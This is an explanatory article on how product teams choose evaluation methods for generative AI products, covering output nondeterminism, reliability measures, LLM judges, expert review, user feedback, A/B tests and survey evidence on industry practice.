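# How to choose an evaluation method for a generative AI product: LLM judges, user feedback, expert review and live tests

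## What is evaluated, and the methods available

Evaluating a generative AI product means finding out whether it does the job its team built it for. Most of these products use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The team combines the model with a prompt (standing instructions) and an interface, often a retrieval step that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and sometimes tools, such as a connection to an order database. If the model also chooses actions and carries them out through the tools, people usually call the product an agent. Teams can judge the product in many ways, from trying it out at a desk to running an experiment on customers, and they find it hard to choose.

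In an invented example, a retailer runs a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month. It answers questions about returns and can issue refunds. It fails in 20% of conversations, or 10,000 a month, and a planned change would cut that to 16%, or 8,000. The team does not know either failure rate. They have the assistant, its conversation logs and the proposed change, and they have to find out whether the change would spare 2,000 customers a month a bad experience.

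### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test runs code on a fixed input and compares the output with the correct one. If a function should return a $40 refund for a certain order and does, the test passes, and it will keep passing unless somebody changes the code.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws from those probabilities at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the output should be identical every time, but in practice it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an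 openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The answers vary because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server that processes many requests together changes that order depending on how many there are, which can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. When the researchers fixed the order regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower (on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26). Most teams rent their model from a provider and cannot fix the order themselves. Yet *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that LLM judges and regression suites, the tests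 a team reruns after each change to check that nothing has got worse, still rely on the assumption that the same input gives the same output.

An agent's actions, as well as its wording, can vary between runs. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. It may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend handing the customer to a human in a third. Token sampling is only one of the causes they list. The retrieval step may also return different documents, a tool may time out, or the order database may have changed since the last run, and model settings can't prevent any of these.

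A single run of a test case is weak evidence, and even an average over many runs can hide how consistently a product fails. Suppose two versions of the retailer's assistant both fail 20% of the time on a set of test cases. The patchy version always fails on a fifth of the cases and never on the others, while the erratic version fails one time in five on every case. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced a measure that distinguishes them. It is called pass^k, and it is the chance that all k runs of a case succeed, averaged over the cases. For three runs it is 80% for the patchy version and 0.8³, about 51%, for the erratic one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency as the average over cases of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a case. That gives the patchy version 1 and the erratic version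 0.36. The patchy version is probably easier to repair, because its failures are limited to particular cases that somebody can find and read. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a team should not count on the next model to remove the problem.

Even if an assistant always gave the same answer to the same question, there would often be no single correct answer to compare it with. A customer who asks how to return a pair of shoes may get a good answer in two sentences or in six, with a link or with the steps written out. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 practitioners at Microsoft who put LLMs into software products, and one of them said the hardest thing had been to answer "What is a bug?" Another described engineers who expected every test to pass,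 as with ordinary code, even though this practitioner considered 63 failures on a benchmark acceptable, as a sign of the system's limits. Some of the Microsoft teams write tests that accept a range of answers, such as any answer close enough to a known good one. This helps when a program can check whether an answer is correct, but tone and clarity mostly remain a matter of judgement.

The same wrong answer can come from different parts of a product. Suppose the retailer's assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the policy says 30. The retrieval step may have fetched last year's policy, the prompt may lack an instruction to prefer the newest document, or the model may have misread the right one. The answer may even have been correct, but the interface cut off the sentence that limits the 60 days to members. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek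 and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in a range of industries. They describe teams that had collected evaluation results but could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault. The parts also interact, so fixing one can make another worse. A manager told Nahar and colleagues that after any change of model or prompt, "you have to go through everything again".

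### Model or product, before release or after

Model-level evaluation covers only the language model. Van der Maden and colleagues define product-level evaluation as covering the complete system in its context of use, including the interface and how people work with it. The 20% failure rate of the retailer's assistant is a product-level figure that does not appear in any public ranking of models.

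A model-level score may reveal little about a product. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical and daily users of AI, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, so the percentage may not hold for other people. The paper's experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers rewrote programming problems from two standard benchmarks to suit particular kinds of user, and had LLM judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, one of two OpenAI models won 9% of the comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the rewritten ones. When the researchers rewrote the problems without regard to the user, it won 8%. The judges were themselves models, so the results call for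 some caution, but a reversal of that size means that a ranking of models can depend on who is asking and how.

The other distinction is between offline evaluation, which uses stored or simulated cases before release, and online evaluation, which uses live traffic after release. In an offline test, the retailer's team could run the customers' messages from 200 old conversations through the changed assistant. But each customer was replying to the old assistant, so if the new one asks a different question, the next stored message no longer fits. Some offline tests therefore have a second language model play the customer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes measurement after release as a necessary complement to tests before release, because those tests mostly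 take place in controlled settings that cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

### Construct, measurement and criterion

The retailer's team would probably say they want the assistant to be helpful. Helpfulness is a construct, the quality of interest. A measurement is a way of observing the construct, here perhaps the task-completion rate, which is the share of conversations in which the customer does what they came to do. A criterion is the level that counts as good enough, such as "at least 90%". Van der Maden and colleagues insist on keeping these decisions separate, because a team that complains that its evaluation "doesn't work" may be having trouble with any one of them.

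The choice of criterion can determine whether a change is released. If every failed conversation is a task left undone, the assistant completes 80% of tasks now and would complete 84% after the change. Neither version meets the rule "at least 90%", but the change would be released under the rule "better than the version in use". Measurement can't settle which rule to use, because that depends on what the retailer thinks it owes its customers and what it can afford.

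A measurement can also miss the construct it is meant to capture. A measure of task completion may count a clear, polite and correct refusal of a refund requested three months too late as a failure, and a refund given by mistake as a success. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from the social sciences for problems with measurements. Systematic errors like this one are problems of validity, while inconsistent results from repeating the same measurement are problems of reliability.

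A pilot study by NIST (2025) illustrates how much the test method can affect the result. NIST used several kinds of test to rate applications on the same construct, roughly whether they did what users needed validly and reliably. Scores ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk. A meal planner scored 6.30 when tested with a fixed list of prompts and 2.80 when people used it in a realistic setting. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 2.36 with people. The pilot covered only a handful of applications, but anyone who saw only the fixed-prompt results would have overestimated the meal planner's risk and underestimated the travel planner's.

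### The methods

Practitioners call it a vibe check when the makers of a system try it out informally, without a set procedure. A designer at the retailer types in a dozen questions that a customer might ask, reads the answers and forms an opinion, which serves as the result of the evaluation. Itzhak and colleagues studied the same habit among people choosing a model and observed that the person adapts both the questions and the standard for judging the answers.

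A code-based check is a deterministic program that inspects an output and returns a pass or a fail. It can also inspect what the product did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a conversation from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the retailer can check whether its payment system recorded the refund that the assistant promised.

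A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models or agents. *Counsel* (2026) describes the retail part of τ-bench as 115 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a store's software tools. A program scores the agent against an answer key, checking that the store's database ends in the correct state and that the agent told the customer what they needed to know, such as the price.

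An LLM judge is a language model that a team prompts to grade an AI system's output against stated criteria, which people choose. It can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two, with or without a reference answer, and many judges also write out their reasons. A team can use both a judge and code to grade the same conversation. In an example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund. A judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while code checks that it verified the customer's identity and processed a refund of no more than $100.

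In expert review, people with professional knowledge of the task judge the outputs themselves. Van der Maden and colleagues met teams that had lawyers check legal accuracy and interior designers score the output of a retail application. For the support assistant, the experts would be senior support staff who know the returns policy and its exceptions.

End-user feedback is what a product's users reveal about its quality. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating or a comment. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, copying an answer or leaving. Nahar and colleagues report that many Microsoft teams track whether customers saw a feature, tried it and kept what it produced. Teams have to infer the user's judgement from such behaviour, which can be difficult because a customer who leaves after one answer may have got what she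 wanted or may have given up.

An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. The retailer could give half its customers the present assistant and half the changed one, and count how many in each group contact support again within a week. A staged release differs because the team chooses who gets the new version first, often its own colleagues, and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. The result of an A/B test is a difference in outcome between the two groups, so the team still has to choose which outcome to compare and measure it by one of the other methods.

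## How product teams choose today

Researchers who have interviewed or surveyed people building generative AI products agree that most teams use human judgement in some form, usually alongside automatic methods. Their findings differ on how many use LLM judges. One group found that three of 19 practitioners used them, while others put the share at about half. None of the researchers had a random sample, so these figures may not hold for the industry.

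### Habits from before ChatGPT

Some of today's evaluation habits predate generative AI products. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) was published half a year before ChatGPT came out. It covers natural language generation (NLG), the research field concerned with programs that write text. The team interviewed 18 people and surveyed 61, most of them researchers. Of the 61, 31 worked only in academia and just six were engineers or data scientists. The team began recruiting through groups they already knew, and they describe their figures as only indicative.

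Of those surveyed, 85% always or often used automatic metrics. A typical one is BLEU, a formula that scores a text by the short word sequences it shares with a reference text. Researchers developed BLEU for machine translation, but 57% of respondents regularly used a metric made for one task on another. BLEU would work badly for the retailer's assistant, because a good two-sentence answer shares few word sequences with a six-sentence reference answer. Only half of respondents agreed that automatic metrics were reliable, yet 54% thought it good practice to use as many of them as possible. One interviewee had accumulated many metrics because each had faults and none covered everything the others did.

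About 77% of them also regularly examined generated texts by hand, but only 38% of that group regularly followed a formal method. One interviewee described informally reading many samples and picking the system that seemed better overall.

Respondents most trusted metrics drawn from how people use a deployed system, which 89% considered reliable, compared with 71% for their own reading of outputs. But only 30% evaluated with users of a deployed system (12% of the academics and 46% of the others), and 42% ranked the ability to deploy among their three tightest constraints. When Zhou and colleagues asked what guided their choices, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations, and 29% put performance in deployment there. One reason is that 77% evaluated partly to report results in a paper, and reviewers expect metrics they know. Product teams have to satisfy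 managers rather than reviewers, and 53% of the non-academics evaluated for their team or manager, compared with 19% of the academics.

### What teams do now

Three groups of researchers have since studied teams that build on LLMs, each in a different part of the industry. Nahar and colleagues followed their interviews at Microsoft with a survey, which they emailed to 12,878 people who had contributed to a repository containing LLM code. They received 332 responses, a rate under 3%, and 182 of these covered the part about LLMs. The people who replied may have cared more about evaluation than those who did not.

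Van der Maden and colleagues looked for people working without the backing of a company like Microsoft. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 people from organisations ranging in size from fewer than five people to more than 500. Only four were software engineers; the others were researchers, designers, data scientists and marketing staff. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the sample was unlikely to include teams that had given up on evaluation.

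Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) focused on agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they did 20 case studies and an online survey, which they publicised at events for agent developers, in an online course and on social media. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 about agents in production or pilot use. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under a new title, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, with the same headline figures.

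All three groups found that teams used a great deal of human judgement. Of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 described collecting user feedback, 15 worked with experts, 13 ran automated tests and 12 did vibe checks. The numbers overlap because most teams combine methods, and they count only who mentioned a method, so they are a poor guide to how much weight it carried. Some vibe checks were much more systematic than others. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, entered the results in a large spreadsheet and scored each out of ten, though she still called the process "based on vibes". A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used his first informal prompts to work out what to look for in the next evaluation, in which users rated a larger set of outputs generated with different models and settings.

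Nahar and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents at Microsoft reported manual effort in testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, but it is a share of people. Their teams could still automate most of their testing and check the rest by hand.

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents undergo human checking, a figure based on 23 of the 31 people who answered the question. Every question in their survey was optional, and this one came in a second part that respondents could skip. If those 31 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. The abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick as many methods as they liked and were not asked which mattered most. Ticking any one of four practices counted as human checking,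 including expert review and having users verify that cited sources support an answer. It is safe to conclude only that about three quarters of this small group had a person checking somewhere. Human checking was somewhat more common for deployed agents than in the full set of responses, which includes prototypes, so teams do not seem to drop it as a product matures.

In 15 of the 20 case studies (75%), the team had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product. Of the five teams that built a set, one started from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and four used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. The interviews suggest why so few teams built one. In regulated fields there is no public data to start from, and two teams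 spent months collecting and labelling their own. For a supplier of communication agents, a set made for one client was of little use for the next, because each client had its own tools and its own local way of speaking.

Teams that build coding agents have an advantage in evaluation because a program can run the agent's code and check whether it works, but this doesn't seem to be enough to establish whether the product is good. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 builders of software engineering agents between February and May 2026, 15 of them at large technology companies, and a later survey of 80 practitioners. One interviewee's company built benchmarks for "almost every feature", and another had a data science team that ran evaluations after every deployment. Yet 18 of the 20 said they had no trustworthy signal of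 whether an agent's output was good. Inherited tests sometimes rejected a better solution than the one the test's author had in mind. Scores varied between identical runs, and one interviewee found that public benchmarks stopped being a useful reference within about three months because developers tuned their systems to them.

At Microsoft, 36.7% of respondents had tried A/B tests to compare versions, and 57% had developed their own metrics with colleagues and experts. All of the A/B testers found the method at least somewhat useful. Of all respondents, 55% found custom metrics at least somewhat useful, while 2% had tried them and did not. Few A/B testers elsewhere have Microsoft's traffic or its ready-made system for running experiments, so a smaller company should not expect the same experience.

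### Why the figures for LLM judges differ

Estimates of how many teams use LLM judges seem to contradict each other because they count different things. The table also includes a vendor survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents, so it has an interest in the results.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
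| Nahar and colleagues, survey | Microsoft staff who work with LLM code | Having tried an LLM judge | 50.6% |
| Nahar and colleagues, interviews | Twelve Microsoft product teams | At least one group in the team uses a judge | 9 of 12 |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | Practitioners at organisations of all sizes | Actively using a judge on the product | 3 of 19 |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 people with deployed agents | Any check by a model that is part of the system | 52% |
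| LangChain | Organisations that already run evaluations | Using a judge | 53.3% |

Differences in wording explain much of the gap. Nahar and colleagues call a method "adopted" if the respondent has tried it, even if they found it useless. Someone who tried a judge for a week and dropped it counts towards the 50.6%, but would not count among the three active users whom van der Maden and colleagues found. The count of three also depends on how "user" is defined. It excludes another interviewee, who worked on an educational platform and had a model point out strong and weak passages in generated stories, then made the decision himself. Some surveys would probably have counted him.

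Pan and colleagues asked a still broader question, about methods "currently integrated into your system" that give the respondent confidence in its output. The group of model-based methods includes several that involve no judge, such as generating an answer five times and keeping the most common version, or estimating how confident the model is in its own answer. So the share using LLM judges in this sample is at most 52% and may be lower. The phrase "integrated into your system" also covers judges that work inside the running product. In two of the case studies, a judge scores each response as it is produced, sends the doubtful ones to an expert and passes the rest, of which people inspect a random sample. A team may well use a judge this way without using one to grade test cases before a release, or the reverse.

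The small samples also make these percentages imprecise. The 52% represents 16 people, and even with random sampling its 95% interval would run from about 35% to 68%. For three out of 19, the interval would run from about 6% to 38%. The ranges barely overlap, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference, but it could explain much of it.

Companies also differ in their resources and their access to customer conversations. Microsoft has built internal frameworks for running LLM judges, and its teams can often call on data scientists, but it forbids developers to read most customer conversations. Some teams therefore have a model read the conversations and report only a verdict, which 24.8% of respondents had tried. At a five-person company, a designer can read the log directly. LangChain's 53.3% figure covers only organisations that already run evaluations, so it leaves out an important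 group, the teams that release products without evaluating them at all. Van der Maden and colleagues heard about some of these teams.

Nahar and colleagues reported the higher figure, although they published their study in 2024, before van der Maden and colleagues began their interviews, so the passage of time probably explains little of the difference. Models have become much more capable since all three groups collected their data, so LLM judges may well be more common now.

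Few teams let an LLM judge decide alone. Of the 16 respondents with model-based checks in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 12 also had people checking, and every case-study team that used a judge paired it with human review. Unreliability may be the reason. In the Microsoft results, 65.6% of respondents agreed that evaluations by LLMs are unreliable and often need repeating before anyone can tell whether a failure is real, and interviewees called the judges "flaky". Still, only 3.3% had tried LLM judges and found them useless, about one in 15 of those who tried. An unreliable judge can still be useful for a first pass if a person confirms what it finds, which is how several of the teams used it.

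Nahar and colleagues also found teams that used a judge where a code-based check would have served better, for instance to decide whether generated code was syntactically correct. A parser checks syntax exactly and costs almost nothing to run, while each judge call costs money and can give the wrong result. The retailer's team would make the same mistake if it used a judge to check whether a refund had gone through. Teams probably do this because it is convenient. Adding a criterion to a working judge takes one more sentence in its prompt, whereas writing a code-based check takes an afternoon.

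The coding-agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed had settled on the opposite order, running executable checks first and using an LLM judge only for what those checks could not decide. In the survey, 78.2% rated this layered approach effective. The survey item also included other advice, such as keeping test sets private and up to date, so the figure does not measure support for this order alone.

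### What decides the choice

Thirteen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had difficulty choosing a method. They were unsure whether to use an LLM judge or user feedback, how to set up the evaluation and whom to involve. A software engineer who built a system for answering questions from company documents said there was "no systematic" way to choose. Another engineer said his team had ended up with "some sort of vibe, feeling". Published frameworks helped little because practitioners could not tell which would work in a product. At Microsoft, 46.5% of respondents agreed that teams select their metrics ad hoc. Without a systematic method, teams seem to choose based on four ordinary considerations.

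Habit is the most visible of them. Several of the 19 carried over measures from older machine learning systems, including BLEU, though one of them found standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product. The coding agent teams also inherited their tests. One of their engineers told Lyu and colleagues that people use the tests because they already exist. An inherited measure is ready on the first day and lets a team compare new results with old ones, but it causes trouble if the team keeps it unchanged after the product changes. For example, a retailer that used to run a menu-based chatbot may have years of data on how many customers reached the end of the menu, but that measure doesn't apply to an assistant that talks freely.

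Methods that are quick to start have an advantage. A vibe check needs no data, budget or permission, which probably explains much of its popularity. Expert time is expensive, and one engineer reported that colleagues resisted testing because they found it boring. Automatic methods also cost money. Suppose the retailer spends five cents to run and grade one stored conversation. A test of 200 conversations, with three runs of each, then costs $30. That is trivial before a monthly release, but testing 20 changes a day would cost $600 a day. A senior support employee who needs three minutes per conversation would take ten hours to read all 200 once.

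In response, the teams that Lyu and colleagues studied rationed their testing by running a representative part of the test set, using smaller models or testing in stages, and 75.3% of survey respondents rated such measures effective. Testing in stages can screen out good versions too early. In Zhou and colleagues' 2022 survey, 47% of respondents who paid crowds of online workers to judge outputs usually did so only for systems that had first scored well on automatic metrics. If the metrics and the human judges disagree, a team that tests in this order may discard the version people would have preferred before any judge has seen it.

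What colleagues and managers can understand also matters, sometimes more than what the team would like to measure. A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that her team had picked the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, with recall, the share of deserving items that received one:

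F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Her audience did not need to know the formula, and she thought that showing precision and recall separately would only confuse them. But a single score can hide important differences. For example, two programs might flag failed conversations for the retailer's staff to review. The first has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, so it finds 9,000 of the month's 10,000 failures but flags 15,000 conversations. The second has a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%, so it finds 6,000 failures and flags about 6,700 conversations. Both have an F1 of 0.72. A manager who saw only that number would think them equally good, although the first gives the staff more than twice as much to read and the second misses 3,000 more failures.

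Sometimes disagreement within a team limits the choice. A researcher at a maker of case management software called a meeting to clarify what everyone meant by evaluation, and found that the designers and product managers were talking about user experience while she and the AI engineers meant something else. They settled on groundedness, which is whether an answer is supported by the documents the customer supplied. The product managers found it the easiest to understand, and it was the option "they were rejecting the least". Groundedness is worth measuring, but it is narrower than what most people at the meeting wanted to know. If the retailer's assistant retrieves last year's returns policy and quotes it faithfully, the answer is grounded even though it misinforms the customer.

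A team that has to win support for evaluation inside its organisation has a good reason to pick a number its managers can follow. A measure that nobody outside the team understands is unlikely to stop a bad release or win money for a better test. Ten of the 19 interviewees had to argue inside their organisations for evaluation to happen, and one designer said that early in a project, user studies counted only so far as they helped it win more funding. The team can still use the fuller figures for its own decisions.

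Finally, teams consider whether they can act on the result. One data scientist chose measurements that he could interpret easily and "actively do something to improve". Van der Maden and colleagues see this as a departure from the researchers of 2022, who responded to doubts about metrics by adding more, whereas these product teams kept fewer. Being able to act on the result is the most defensible of the four reasons, because an evaluation that cannot change anything is wasted effort. It was also the hardest to satisfy, as 17 of the 19 had collected results they did not know how to turn into improvements.

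Nobody has measured which of the four criteria influences teams most, and they often favor the same method, since a familiar metric tends to be cheap and easy to explain. But a method can meet all four and still not help the team answer its question. If the retailer's team chose this way, it would probably try a dozen questions on the changed assistant, glance at the thumbs-down count and perhaps use an LLM judge to check whether the answers match the policy documents. In a dozen conversations, it should expect an average of 2.4 failures if the failure rate is still 20%, and 1.9 if it has fallen to 16%. The team could be pleased either way and still not know whether the change had spared 2,000 customers a month a bad experience.

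## Why few academic evaluation frameworks are used in products

An evaluation framework is a structured method for deciding what to assess, how to measure it and how to interpret the result. Researchers have published many, but a researcher who worked on filtering media content at a large organisation looked for one and ended up building her own tools. She told van der Maden and colleagues that the frameworks she found were "all academic and none of them have been tested in product", so she did not know which was best.

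Her complaint is largely fair, although "academic" is only partly accurate because company researchers wrote at least three of the five frameworks in the table below. None of the five was published with a trial on a live product. Companies have since published frameworks that they do use on live products, but they did not compare these with any alternative, so a team still can't tell which framework is best.

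### Five frameworks and what their creators tried them on

The five frameworks are different kinds of things. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released by a Stanford University group in 2022, compares models on a common set of tasks. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers six principles and a checklist for work with human reviewers. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports on trying out EvaluLLM, a prototype tool for setting up LLM judges, with practitioners. The newest, the Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite, is a list of the tests and records that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends for every LLM application.

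| Framework | What a team would do | What its creators tried it on | Trial on a live product |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Compare models on predefined tasks | Models alone, with no product around them | None; it ranks models |
| ConSiDERS-The-Human | Plan human reviews around six principles, including consistency and user experience | No new trial; the argument draws on earlier studies, many from psychology | None reported |
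| Four-level measurement framework | Define the concept, list its observable signs, build the measuring tool, then test its validity | Worked examples, chiefly text that demeans social groups | None reported, though the group mentions its work in industry |
| EvaluLLM | Describe criteria in words, let an LLM judge compare outputs in pairs, then check it against blind human choices | Eight practitioners, one headline-writing task, ten examples | None; it was a proof of concept |
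| Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite | Keep a set of test cases, explicit pass rules, versioned prompts and a sample that people have checked | Two small models run locally, with 30 cases for each of three tasks | None reported |

Elangovan and colleagues worked at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business. EvaluLLM came from IBM Research, and 17 of the 20 people behind the four-level framework were at Microsoft Research. All three companies also had product teams, so distance from industry can't fully explain the missing trials.

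Commey's experiment comes closest to product work. It tested five versions of a prompt on extracting data, answering from documents with citations, and following instructions. With one of the two models, adding a set of generic rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of passing document answers from 26 out of 30 to 9. This result is a good reason to rerun tests after every prompt change, but it does not show that a team with the full suite releases better products than a team without it. The experiment also used fewer cases per task than the 100 that Commey suggests as a minimum for an early-stage system.

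The best counterexample to the complaint is EvalAssist, the successor to EvaluLLM. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) report in *EvalAssist* that more than 700 people inside IBM had used the tool, which lets them write criteria, try them on a few outputs and see a warning when the LLM judge's verdict depends on the order of the options. That number measures interest, and the group reports no effect on any product. The tool can still produce poor evaluations. In the group's studies, some users wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, while others left key terms so vague that the result depended on how the judge interpreted them.

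### What keeps frameworks out of products

A published test has to suit many users, so it may not fit a particular product. A media researcher gave the example of a list of banned words, which may work well elsewhere but fails on a music catalogue because the lyrics contain every word on the list and one artist is called Child Abuse. Several of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used public rankings to shortlist models, but none reported running a large general benchmark on the finished product.

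Many products also lack an agreed right answer, which makes a framework hard to validate. The team behind Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into AI-generated podcasts, wanted to know whether the podcasts were entertaining, but found yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate because humour depends so much on context. Another practitioner described think-aloud sessions in which users were delighted by results that the engineers saw as bugs. Even one person's ratings may change. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again after a short interval. And a data scientist told Pan and colleagues at IBM that clients commonly don't know what they want. A framework can give such clients a procedure for deciding, but they still have to do most of the work themselves.

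When a supplier serves many businesses, the right answer differs between them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes agents at Meta that answer customers on behalf of merchants. "We ship to that address in three days" may be true for one merchant and false for another. Merchants also write their own procedures, such as asking for an order number before an email address. No shared answer key can cover all these differences. A public benchmark that assumed a 60-day returns policy would mark the retailer's assistant wrong for correctly telling customers that they have 30 days.

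The most informative test cases are real conversations, which outsiders rarely get to see. At Microsoft, where developers can't read most of them either, 42.1% of the respondents surveyed by Nahar and colleagues agreed that their test cases depended heavily on synthetic data. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a digital bank, masks names and other identifiers, removes sensitive financial details, and limits who may open the logs and for how long. Researchers without that access test on public material, which is why the EvaluLLM participants were judging headlines for CNN and Daily Mail articles. A method that works on headlines may also work on conversations about refunds, but only someone with access to those conversations can test it on them.

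Academic careers depend on publishing papers, and Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers expect familiar metrics. A comparison on a public dataset also doesn't require the working software and users that a usability study does. Elangovan and colleagues searched 20 years of papers in the main archive of language-processing research for titles containing "human" and "eval". Of the papers they found, only 16 (under 7%) mentioned user experience in the title or abstract.

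Even results from the same public dataset may not be comparable. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to validate LLM judges. The original raters saw five summaries at a time and scored each one's fluency from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested judges on SummEval, only one kept the original definition of fluency, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. A practitioner who read all three could not safely conclude which judge was better.

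Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A team that builds its evaluation around a public benchmark therefore has to keep checking that it still works.

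Finally, a framework takes time to learn. The media researcher thought that the "cost of learning" the new evaluation platforms often outweighed the benefit, so teams fall back on spreadsheets, which are quick to start but hard to maintain. If two people at the retailer need a week to learn and try one framework, trying all five in the table would take them five weeks. If the planned change to the assistant works as hoped, releasing it immediately would spare about 2,300 customers a bad experience in that time.

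Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. At Microsoft, only 15.4% of respondents had adopted the company's own frameworks for running LLM judges, less than a third of the share who had tried a judge at all. The effort of learning the frameworks and their poor fit to particular products could probably explain this, but academic incentives and secrecy between organisations hardly could, since the frameworks were internal. Respondents complained that the company's evaluation infrastructure was inflexible and poorly documented. One engineer described finding two weeks of data missing from a dashboard and having to track down someone on another team to fix it.

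### Frameworks that companies run themselves

Since the media researcher's interview in the first half of 2025, Nubank and Meta have both published frameworks that they run on live products. Luo and Gao cite Nubank's framework as a precedent for their own.

Gupta and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team edits one part of an agent's prompt, tests the new version offline with LLM judges, and runs A/B tests on the promising ones. Nubank used this cycle on five customer-support agents. After each conversation, the bank asked customers how likely they were to recommend the service. The resulting transactional net promoter score rose for all five agents, by 4.5 to 40 percentage points.

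The A/B tests are good evidence that customers preferred the new agents to what they had before, but much weaker evidence for the evaluation framework, because they compared versions of an agent that had all gone through the same framework. The first card-delivery agent could only search help articles and pass the customer to a person. Later ones could look up where a card was and order a replacement. Customers would probably have welcomed those abilities however the team had evaluated them.

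To test the framework itself, Nubank would have had to give it to some teams and withhold it from others, and five agents would be too few. If the bank had randomly assigned the framework to three of five teams and it made no difference, those three would still be the best three one time in ten by chance, because there are ten ways to pick three teams out of five.

Gupta and colleagues also found that versions with fewer failures in offline tests tended to please customers more in live use. This supports their claim that offline results predict live ones, with two reservations. The team used offline scores to discard unpromising versions, so nobody knows how much customers would have liked those. The best versions cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points, and a method that detects an improvement that large may miss the drop from 20% to 16% that the retailer hopes for.

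Luo and Gao acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Their study is observational, tracking the system over time without a control group. In the months when the system's accuracy improved, Meta revised the guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes. The data come from a single organisation, and the comparisons between judges and people have no confidence intervals.

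They also report that a panel of judges had been in production for over a year before its first audit, which found that it detected the agent's own failures no better than chance. A framework described as "tested in product" may therefore have run on live traffic for a long time, and people may have found it useful, without anyone checking whether its verdicts are right.

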